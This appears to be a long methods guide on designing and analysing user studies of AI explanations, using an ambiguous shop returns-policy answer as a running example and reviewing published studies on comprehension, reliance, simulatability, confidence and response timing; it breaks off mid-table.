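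Participants need to be able to read the answers but should not already know the facts. An employee who knows that the shop takes any pump will choose the intended reading however the sentence is worded. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested prior knowledge by giving 50 people 32 factual questions, and kept 12 that fewer than half of them answered correctly.

As a side effect, that filter made participants more likely to agree with incorrect answers than with correct ones, because questions that most people get wrong tend to have wrong answers that sound better than the right ones. In the main experiment, when answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of the incorrect answers and 67.2% of the correct ones. It would be safer to keep questions on which people score close to chance.

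Participants can also know too little. Spillner and colleagues cite the argument that an explanation improves decisions only if people know enough to spot bad reasoning. They chose Eurovision because most people have some intuition about songs. In a small trial, people who had only the artist, country and lyrics judged 66% of songs correctly, compared with 84% for people who saw the performance. As a compromise, participants in the main study got the lyrics and 20 seconds of audio. In the returns study, the policy page can provide the knowledge participants need, so they don't have to be shop staff.

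Payment affects how much effort people make. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* paid everyone a flat $3.75, or about $14.70 an hour at the median completion time. Spillner and colleagues offered a place on a leaderboard. Palod and colleagues paid $0.25 per correct judgement, which gives people a direct reason to get the answer right but may be too little to make them check. At $14.70 an hour, 30 seconds on the policy page is worth about $0.12, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct judgement by about 49 percentage points. If checking takes ten seconds, it needs to raise that chance by only about 16 points.

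Researchers also choose how many answers are wrong. An even split gives the most precise comparison between right and wrong answers. With 20 answers, the variance of that comparison is 2.8 times as large when 18 are right and two are wrong as when ten are right and ten are wrong. But an assistant that is wrong half the time is unlike most products, and people who notice may stop trusting it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* used an even split and didn't tell participants the error rate or whether each answer was right. Researchers who want a realistic level of trust could include fewer wrong answers and recruit more people.

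### Why 200 choices can be worth only 71

Suppose 20 people each make ten choices between an answer with an explanation and the same answer without one, and they prefer the explanation in 120 of the 200 cases. If the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 60% would run from about 53% to 67%, and the researchers could conclude that people prefer explanations. But someone who likes long answers will tend to choose the explanation every time, so their tenth choice adds less information than a new participant's first choice.

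The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike two choices by the same person are. It is 0 if knowing one choice doesn't help predict another and 1 if each person always chooses the same way. With m choices per person, the variance of the overall average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, the 1 represents the ordinary variance of a single choice, and the second term accounts for its correlation with the same person's other m − 1 choices. With 10 choices per person and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 choices give about as much information as 200 / 2.8 ≈ 71 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to about 49% to 71%, which includes an even split.

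Asking the same 20 people for more choices hardly helps. If they make 20 choices each, the 400 choices are equivalent to only 83 independent ones, and further choices could never raise that figure above 100. Recruiting 20 more people, so that 40 people make ten choices each, also gives 400 choices, but these are equivalent to 143 independent ones.

Selecting which choices to analyze can make the problem worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) warns that when researchers pool all the moments of low trust, generally distrustful people contribute more of them than others do. An apparent effect of low trust may then partly reflect differences between people.

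### One condition per person, or all of them

In a between-person design, each participant sees one condition. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions and gave them eight problems. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) crossed three levels of accuracy with three kinds of explanation. Each person saw one of the nine combinations, to avoid effects of learning and familiarity. In a within-person design, each participant sees every condition. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* gave each person eight questions, one for each combination of correct or incorrect answer, explanation or none, and sources or none.

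Ambiguous answers make carry-over between conditions a serious risk. A participant who reads the explanation "Only the filters have to be blue" learns that an adjective may describe one noun or two. If a later answer mentions "cheap hoses and clamps" without an explanation, they are more likely to look for both readings. Comprehension without explanations then goes up, so the explanations seem less helpful than they are. Participants who see answers both with and without explanations can also guess what the researchers are comparing and give the ratings they think the researchers want.

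A within-person design is more precise than a between-person design with the same number of people. A person who likes long answers likes them in both conditions, so that preference cancels out when researchers compare the two. To match this precision, a between-person design needs (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) / (1 − ICC) times as many people, where m is the number of judgements per person and ICC is the intraclass correlation. With ten judgements each and an ICC of 0.2, the ratio is 2.8 / 0.8 = 3.5, so a between-person study needs 140 people to match a within-person study of 40. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone equally and that seeing one condition doesn't affect judgements in the other.

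In the within-person design, researchers should rotate the sentences across conditions so that nobody reads two versions of the same sentence. With 40 sentences and five conditions, they would make five lists, each with eight sentences per condition. Every sentence would appear in a different condition on each list.

Dinu and colleagues combined the two designs by showing each person only one kind of explanation while varying the number of features in the chart from one comparison to the next. The same approach would suit the returns study. Each participant would see only placebos or only right explanations, while the wording and truth of the answers varied. In a blind preference test, however, participants must see both versions to choose between them.

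### Allowing for differences between people and sentences

Sentences vary, as people do, so the number of answers in a study matters as well as the number of participants. A study in which 500 people read the same four ambiguous answers still has a very small sample of ambiguous answers. Dinu and colleagues found that the comparison shown mattered more than the person judging it. The 2019 trust study reduced the influence of particular wording by dividing its tweets into ten separate sets of 15 and giving each person one set at random.

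A mixed model includes both kinds of variation. For comprehension of the ambiguous answers, it could be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + u + v

where p is the probability that a particular person understands a particular sentence. "Explanation" is 1 for the right explanation and 0 for the placebo, u is the person's effect and v is the sentence's. With b₀ = 0.32 and b₁ = 2.27, an average reader understands an average sentence 58% of the time with the placebo and 93% with the explanation. A careful reader with u = 1 would understand it 79% of the time with the placebo. For a hard sentence with v = −1, an average reader would manage 34%.

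The model treats u and v as random effects, meaning that the people and sentences in the study are samples from larger populations, and it estimates how much each population varies. The interval around b₁ can then reflect uncertainty about new readers and new sentences. If the explanation helps much more for some people or sentences than for others, the model also needs random effects for that difference, or the interval will be too narrow. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* included random effects for participants and questions.

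*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) instead estimated a separate fixed level for each person and task, and widened its standard errors to allow for related judgements by the same person or about the same task. It also ran what it called a placebo test to check for faults in the random assignment or the analysis. In groups where the two versions were identical, it still assigned the version labels and compared the results. Trust differed by only 0.012 to 0.028 points, which is what chance would produce.

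### Why interactions need larger samples

A main effect is the effect of an explanation averaged over true and false answers. An interaction is the difference between the explanation's effects on true and false answers. Researchers need about four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size.

Suppose 400 people make one decision each, in four groups of 100 defined by whether they see an explanation or a placebo and whether the answer is true or false. If about half the decisions in each group are right, the share of right decisions in each group has a variance of about 0.25 / 100 = 0.0025.

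- **Main effect:** The researchers average two groups, average the other two, and subtract. The variance is (4 × 0.0025) / 4 = 0.0025, so the standard error is 5 percentage points.
- **Interaction:** They subtract one difference from another, so all four variances count in full. The variance is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, and the standard error is 10 points.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times its standard error. The 400 people are therefore enough to detect a main effect of 14 points. Detecting an interaction of 14 points takes 1,600 people, and one of seven points takes 6,400.

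Researchers must also decide whether the interaction for agreement or for accuracy answers their question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, explanations without sources raised agreement with the AI by 11.0 points when it was correct and by 4.6 points when it was incorrect. The interaction for agreement is the difference between these effects, 6.4 points, and the paper reports no significant interaction for this measure. Agreeing with an incorrect answer is a mistake, so the explanations lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the AI was incorrect. The interaction for accuracy is therefore 15.6 points, and it was statistically significant.

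The agreement figure better shows whether explanations helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If explanations made people accept both kinds of answer ten percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by ten points on correct answers and fall by ten on incorrect ones. The accuracy interaction would be 20 points, even though people had become no better at telling the two apart.

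When participants make repeated judgements, researchers can estimate the sample size they need by simulation. They generate many artificial datasets with the effect they expect, run the planned analysis on each and count how often it detects the effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* used this method on pilot data and set a minimum of 300 participants.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the design and analysis plan before collecting data. For the returns study, the plan would name the intended reading of each sentence, the main comparison, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* set rules in advance to exclude anyone who finished in under five minutes, scored below 80% on an attention check or wrote an off-topic reply. These rules removed 12 of its 320 participants. Without such rules, researchers can try several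 reasonable exclusions and keep the one that gives the best result, perhaps without realising it.

Measuring several outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. If a study tests comprehension, time, preference and trust, and the explanation affects none of them, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result. The simplest solution is to name one main outcome, which should usually be comprehension in a study of ambiguity.

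If all four outcomes matter equally, researchers can use the Holm correction. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them in turn with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for comprehension, 0.02 for preference, 0.03 for time and 0.20 for trust. Only comprehension is significant, since 0.004 is below 0.0125. Testing stops at preference because 0.02 is above 0.0167, so time isn't significant either, although both would have been if tested alone.

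A non-significant result does not show that an explanation has no effect. Lukassen and colleagues treated effects within roughly five percentage points of zero as too small to matter, and calculated the probability that the true effect was that small. Their first experiment compared full information, including an explanation, with a basic description of the forecast. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the probability that it was negligible was only 35%, far below the 95% they required. The experiment therefore did not establish whether the full information helped.

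### Language models in place of participants

User studies are slow and expensive, and Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involve people. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether multimodal models, which process images as well as text, could replace participants. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared how the models and people ranked the explanations, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

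| Task | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Rating interest in a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from examples | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with AI advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | 0.57 |
| Rating plans for getting a loan approved | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, but a model could score well on some tasks by chance. The learning, income and diabetes tasks each compared only three conditions, and a model that ordered them at random would score 0.5 or better half the time.

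Models diverged from people most clearly when trying to improve the diabetes classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored −0.50 on this task, although each scored 1.00 on the learning and income tasks. The human averages in the diabetes study were close together, and some models misread the data or repeated changes that had already failed. Models were so good at identifying people's professions from short biographies unaided that explanations could do little to help. Kenny and colleagues moved that task to an appendix and used the income task as their main test of reliance.

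According to their analysis, a model that gets the scores wrong will still rank two versions correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between people's scores. Suppose people understand the ambiguous answer 58% of the time with the placebo and 93% with the right explanation, while a model scores 90% and 99%. The model overestimates comprehension by 32 and 6 points, a difference of 26, which is smaller than the human gap of 35. It therefore ranks the explanation first but puts its benefit at nine points instead of 35. The gap between the placebo and the answer alone was only three points, so small differences in the model's errors could reverse that order.

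Running one model 100 times is not equivalent to testing 100 participants. Kenny and colleagues note that repeated samples capture variation in the model's output, which may not match the variation among people. They recommend using models to complement user studies. In a study of ambiguous answers, a model might help find faulty test questions before the pretest, but it can't show how long a person needs to understand a sentence.

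## Testing whether readers understood

A reader who has understood an ambiguous answer should be able to pick out the intended reading, put it in their own words and use it to settle a case that the answer doesn't mention. Researchers can test each of these abilities, but much of the literature on AI explanations tests whether people can predict what the model will do. A person can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of test determines what researchers can conclude.

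### What each test can establish

| Test | Example | What success shows | How to succeed without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reading | "Which pumps can go back: all of them, or only blue ones?" | The reader recognises the intended reading | Guess |
| Paraphrasing | "In your own words, which pumps can go back?" | The reader can state it | Copy the explanation |
| Applying it to a new case | "Can a red pump be returned?" | The reader can use it | Guess |
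| Forward simulation | "A customer asks about a red pump. What will the assistant reply?" | The reader can predict the assistant's output | Give the shop's real policy, if the assistant is usually right |
| Counterfactual simulation | "The assistant said yes to a red pump after 10 days. What would it say after 40?" | The reader can predict how a change affects the output | Repeat the original reply, if most changes make no difference |
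| Self-rating | "How well do you understand the answer, from 1 to 7?" | The reader feels they understand | Give a high rating |

A customer may correctly understand that any pump can be returned and still fail to predict the assistant's next reply, because the assistant may contradict itself. In a study of ambiguous answers, simulation, which asks readers to predict the assistant's replies, is therefore a useful test of understanding only if the explanation describes how the assistant works.

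People can also read a display correctly without knowing what it means. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of explanations of a cancer-risk calculator on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each explanation gave a percentage for each of six facts about a patient, such as age or difficulty swallowing. Most participants could name the most important fact, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three of four right. When they then chose from four descriptions of what the percentages meant, the public did about as well as chance, and the students clearly beat chance for only one of the two methods of calculating the percentages. Rago and colleagues accept that this question may have been too hard.

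Asking readers to paraphrase an ambiguous answer has an advantage over asking them to choose from a list of possible readings, because the list shows that there is more than one. However, someone has to mark the paraphrases, and readers who have seen an explanation can repeat it without understanding it.

### Predicting what the model will do

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a counterfactual test as two predictions:

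- **Without the explanation:** ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- **With the explanation:** ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here P is the person or program making the prediction, x is the original question with its context, y is the model's answer, x′ is the changed question and e is the explanation. The explanation's effect is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answer to x′ with the explanation (ŷ₂) minus the share that match without it (ŷ₁). If 60 of 100 people correctly predict the assistant's reply about a 40-day-old pump without the explanation, and 75 do with it, the effect is 15 percentage points.

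In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their results are much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident. Even the rise in confidence may partly come from practice, because participants made the predictions without explanations first.

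The effect also depended on how the researchers changed the question. Accuracy rose by six points when they added background facts and fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions. Participants' written reasons suggest how an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

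Explanations can mislead language models in a similar way when the models make the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that five models predicted no better with ordinary explanations than with the conversation alone. Explanations from models with extra training helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer that were often wrong.

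### When the explanation gives away the answer

Leakage occurs when an explanation contains the answer to the test question. For example, LIME explanations, which estimate how much each feature pushed a prediction up or down, usually come with the model's predicted probability. If researchers ask participants to predict the model's output for the case being explained, the participants only have to read that number.

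Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a forward test to prevent this. The participants, 32 undergraduates, predicted how a model would classify film reviews or people's incomes:

1. They studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
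4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

The new cases came without explanations, so no explanation could reveal the model's answer. The predictions in step 2 showed how much people could learn from the examples alone. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of cases that the model had classified correctly and incorrectly, so anyone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Participants had to predict every case, so they could not skip the hard ones.

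Few explanations clearly helped. Across forward and counterfactual tests, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 20). Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (95% interval about 1 to 18). Each was the only significant result in its set of ten comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a Holm correction. Participants also saw the examples and the test cases twice, so practice may account for some of the gain. A separate group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much.

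Researchers who replace participants with language models face the same problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's output, also with equal numbers of right and wrong classifications. On several datasets the models scored above 70% when given the class names but no examples or explanations. They were solving the task themselves and often making the same mistakes as the classifier. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this, but then an explanation can score well just by revealing what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues wrote dummy explanations that did only that, and these beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a dummy as a check.

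The explanation of an ambiguous answer is supposed to state the intended reading, so someone who reads "pumps of any colour can go back" can answer the question about a red pump without looking at the assistant's answer. That is fine if the shop only wants customers to know the rule. To show that the explanation helped people understand the answer, researchers need a question that requires both texts, such as whether a red pump can go back after 40 days, since only the answer gives the 30-day limit. They could check that the question requires both by showing a few people the explanation alone.

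Hase and Bansal's rule of testing readers on different cases from those explained also needs adapting. The test should keep the same answer but change the case, for example by asking about a different pump, because learning that "blue" describes only the filters in one answer doesn't help a reader decide whether "cheap hoses and clamps" in another includes expensive clamps.

### Whether more correct explanations help more

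Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, preregistered a forward simulation study with 200 people. Participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short section contained a peak or a valley. Each line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured highlight, to know where to look. The highlight itself didn't reveal whether the section held a peak or a valley.

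Each participant saw highlights at one of four levels of correctness. At the 85% level, for example, 85% of the highlighted area covered the right section and the rest covered an irrelevant part next to it. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's decision after each one, then predicted its decisions on 20 test lines without feedback. Random guessing would get 50% right on average. The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

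| Correctness of highlight | Average accuracy | d against 100% | d against the level above | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −0.31 | −0.31 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −0.76 | −0.51 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −0.87 | −0.15 | 2 of 48 |

Making explanations more correct did not always improve understanding. Readers' accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not drop significantly from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points, or two extra mistakes in 20. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the 95% interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

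Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which explanations stop helping. But accuracy at 70% was already close to chance, so it couldn't fall much further. Every group saw some kind of highlight, so the study can't show whether a poor highlight is worse than none.

Scores varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which would happen only about 0.6% of the time by guessing. Many of the others scored near chance. When the highlights were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. A better explanation seems to have increased the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than helping everyone a little.

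Participants who predicted the AI well could not always describe its rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have learned to use the highlight without knowing why it worked, and others may have struggled to put a shape into words. The descriptions were also difficult to mark, and the two people who independently marked all 200 initially agreed on 86.5%.

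A one-sentence explanation of a returns policy usually gives either the right reading or the wrong one, so it has no exact equivalent of this kind of partial correctness. A longer explanation with one false sentence would be a closer match.

### What people infer from missing information

A reader can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with 200 people and four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it gave and one about information it left out, with "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation" as the possible answers.

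One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model. It didn't show whether a higher value raised or lowered the predicted risk. So "cannot infer" was the right response to the statement that raising body mass index and insulin would increase the risk, even though that sounds medically plausible.

| Explanation | Right about information it gave |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements change the prediction | 85% |
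| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

On questions about information that the explanations left out, the highest score was 39%, for the explanation that gave the smallest change. Random guessing among the three responses would score 33%. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of their eight questions, although it was the right response to four. They may have been reluctant to choose it because people expect test questions to have an answer.

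Participants who misread the missing information were more confident than those who recognised it was missing. The difference was significant for the bar chart and the full model structure, but not for the other two kinds of explanation.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their evidence is limited because the four kinds of explanation differed in format and content and came with different questions. Participants who did better on questions about the stated information were not significantly better or worse at recognising what was missing. Still, a test covering only stated information would have missed many of the errors.

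*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes combining explanations to reduce such misreadings. In the returns example, a simpler remedy is to add a sentence such as "This answer doesn't cover how much money you get back."

### Why people overrate their understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the original research by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. People felt they knew how bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Michael Chromik and colleagues later found that people who saw explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

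These experiments suggest two ways to expose the illusion. Researchers can ask people to rate their understanding, explain the mechanism step by step and then rate themselves again. Or they can ask people for a prediction and compare its accuracy with their rating. For the returns assistant, the explanation question might be "How does the assistant decide which policy applies to your order?" and the prediction question might be "What will it reply if you ask about a red pump?"

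An ambiguous sentence can produce a different kind of overconfidence. A customer who has noticed only the wrong reading will describe it fluently and stay just as confident afterwards. Asking the customer about a red pump will therefore reveal the mistake, while asking for a detailed account won't.

Some studies rely on ratings alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. With no questions that had right answers, the experiment can't show whether people understood more or only felt that they did. Other studies give reason for doubt:

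- In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of people with the least correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's accuracy was close to chance. With fully correct highlights, 59% agreed.
- Rago and colleagues found that the public rated their understanding of one method's text explanations at 6.55 out of 10, compared with 5.62 for another method's charts. People were no better at recognising what the first method's percentages meant.
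- Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, although their data couldn't rule out a modest link.

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding. Trust can also fall when comprehension rises, as it did with the charts of a biased model.

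### A question set for the returns policy

The full set takes each reader of "You can return blue filters and pumps within 30 days" through four steps:

1. **Rate:** "How well do you understand this answer, from 1 to 7?"
2. **Paraphrase:** "In your own words, which filters and which pumps can go back?"
3. **Apply:** the seven questions below, each with the options "yes", "no" and "the text does not say".
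4. **Rate again:** the question from step 1.

The paraphrase comes before the seven questions because the questions could alert readers to the second interpretation. The assistant's answer stays on screen so the questions test comprehension rather than memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

The instructions tell readers that the answer covers every filter and pump the shop takes back. Without that instruction, a reader could reasonably say the text doesn't rule out returning a red filter.

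| Question | Intended reading: any pump | Other reading: only blue pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a red pump be returned after 10 days? | Yes | No |
| 2. Can a red filter be returned after 10 days? | No | No |
| 3. Can a blue pump be returned after 10 days? | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Can a white pump be returned after 40 days? | No | No |
| 5. Can a blue filter and a white pump both be returned after 20 days? | Yes | No |
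| 6. Will the shop refund the full price of a returned pump? | The text does not say | The text does not say |
| 7. Does a pump have to be blue to be returned? | No | Yes |

Questions 1, 5 and 7 distinguish the two readings. The right answer to question 7 is "no", so someone who answers "yes" to everything won't appear to have understood. Questions 2, 3 and 4 have the same answer under both readings and help identify careless or confused readers. Question 6 tests whether readers invent a detail, since many people will assume a return means a full refund.

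Researchers should not just add up the seven marks. A reader who consistently chooses the wrong interpretation still gets questions 2, 3, 4 and 6 right, for a score of four out of seven. Someone guessing at random among the three options would average only 2.3.

The usual correction for guessing doesn't solve this. If R responses are right, W are wrong and each question has k options, the corrected score is

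R − W / (k − 1)

The formula assumes that every wrong response is an unlucky guess, but a person who takes the other reading of an ambiguous sentence isn't guessing. With two options, someone who guesses will be right as often as wrong, so the formula has each wrong response cancel a right one.

Responses to questions 1, 5 and 7 separate guessing from misreading. If people who guess choose "yes" or "no" at random and ignore the third option, their responses have eight equally likely patterns. One matches the intended reading, one matches the other reading and six match neither. The invented results below are for 100 people who read the answer without an explanation.

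| Responses to questions 1, 5 and 7 | Readers | Estimated guessers among them | Readers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no (intended reading) | 55 | 2 | 53 |
| No, no, yes (other reading) | 33 | 2 | 31 |
| Any other pattern | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The 12 people with mixed patterns should be six-eighths of all the guessers, so there are about 16 guessers. Two of them probably produced each consistent pattern by luck. That leaves an estimated 53 people who understood the answer as intended and 31 who took the other reading.

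Applying the usual formula to question 1 alone would greatly underestimate how many people understood. The 53 people who understood and half of the 16 guessers would get it right, making 61 right and 39 wrong. The corrected score would be 61 − 39 = 22, because the formula counts the 31 people who misread the sentence as unlucky guessers.

Question 6 needs its own score. If 45 of the 100 readers choose "the text does not say", the formula for three options gives 45 − 55 / 2 = 17.5. That is probably too low, because the formula assumes a third of guessers would choose this response. Xuan and colleagues' participants chose the equivalent option for fewer than a quarter of their questions, even though it was right for half of them. The raw 45% is therefore worth reporting beside the corrected figure.

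## Measuring how long understanding takes

Two explanations can lead equally many readers to the intended reading but take different amounts of time to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people from the moment a task appeared until they pressed "submit". They also scored each response as right or wrong and asked people how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

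Participants used lists of rules to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, the recommendation was dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy. Each extra rule added about one second to response time, while each newly defined concept added about six. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the list named a concept than when it stated the conditions in full wherever they applied.

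None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they suspect this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed them. Participants mostly rated the tasks that took them longer as more difficult, but they were online workers who earned more per hour by finishing sooner, which may be why they preferred the quicker explanations.

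Lage and colleagues reported times for right responses only. This is reasonable, because the time someone takes to reach a wrong response isn't the time they took to understand, but it can mislead when an explanation changes how many people get the question right. Suppose 55 of 100 readers understand a returns policy without an explanation, in 12 seconds on average, and 93 understand it with one. If the explanation slows those 55 people to 14 seconds and the other 38 take 20, the average for all 93 is about 16.5 seconds. The explanation appears to add 4.5 seconds, although it slowed the original 55 people by only two. Researchers should therefore also report the times of all readers.

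### Where the clock starts and stops

To answer "Can a grey pump be returned?", a reader must read the text, work out which pumps it covers, read the question, decide and click. These stages overlap in practice, but separating them shows what a recorded time includes. At 240 words a minute, the ten-word answer about blue filters and pumps takes 2.5 seconds to read, 14 words of added text take 3.5 seconds and the six-word question takes 1.5 seconds. The other times in this table are invented.

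| Stage (seconds) | Answer alone | With placebo | With right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Read the added text | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Work out the meaning | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Read the question | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Decide | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Click | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **10.5** | **14.0** | **10.5** |

The explanation saves 3.5 seconds of interpretation but takes 3.5 seconds to read, so the total time is the same as for the answer alone. Comparing the explanation with the placebo isolates the saving, because both groups read the same amount of text. The shop would care about the total time, while a researcher studying whether the explanation makes the answer easier to interpret would care about the comparison with the placebo.

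Starting the clock at a different point can hide the time saved or exaggerate it. If the clock starts when readers click "continue" to see the question, all three groups take 3.5 seconds, because they have already worked out the meaning. If it starts when readers finish the explanation, but at the very beginning for people who don't have one, readers with an explanation take 4.5 seconds and those without take 10.5, so the explanation seems to save six seconds.

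Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also started timing late. Their 320 participants used a table of facts to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. One group saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, and the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and timing started once the last word was on screen. For people without an explanation, timing started when the prediction appeared. People with explanations could therefore study the facts and begin reading before they were timed.

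How much reading time this left out depends on the length of the explanation. The software added a quarter-second delay 25% of the time. If it did this for each word, 100 words would take about six seconds to appear, while a person reading 240 words a minute would need 25 seconds to read them. The recorded time would then include about 19 seconds of reading as well as the time spent deciding.

Response times differed between the four groups (p = 0.03), mainly because people took much longer after extremely persuasive explanations. However, times in that group varied widely, and the analysis was exploratory. The three groups with explanations were timed the same way and read texts of similar length, so comparisons among them are more reliable than comparisons with the group that saw only the prediction. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly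 more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* measured the time from when a page opened until participants submitted their ratings, during which they could open other tabs. The researchers had decided in advance not to treat page time as a measure of mental effort, and their results support that decision. In the main sample of 128 people, explanations raised the median page time from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. In an earlier sample of 63 people, who used the same questionnaire but read explanations by an older model, the median rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds.

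Page time can still show that people did not read an explanation in full. The explanation of a circuit-board image in that study had about 200 words, which take 50 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time spent on ratings, so at least half of the participants could not have read all of it at an ordinary speed. Yet this page had the largest rise in self-rated understanding, at 0.53 points on a five-point scale.

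In the returns study, timing should start when the text appears and stop when the reader answers a single question, such as the one about a grey pump. A separate group should answer this timed question, because the full question set described earlier begins with a rating and a paraphrase, and its readers would spend much of the timed period typing. Researchers could calculate more than one measure if they recorded when the text appears, when the question appears and when the reader responds.

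### People who take longer may not be reading more carefully

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, the team that ran the earlier Eurovision experiment, had 283 people predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice after looking at the student's data, then a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers timed both. The time for the final choice includes reading the explanation and reconsidering, but not the first look at the data.

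The median final decision took 5.9 seconds. Decisions took 1.9 times as long with the important data highlighted as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, although all three formats gave the same kind of information about which facts mattered. People took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. They also took longer over the final choice if they had been slow to make the first.

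Longer decisions were not more accurate:

| Time taken | First choices that were right | Final choices that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
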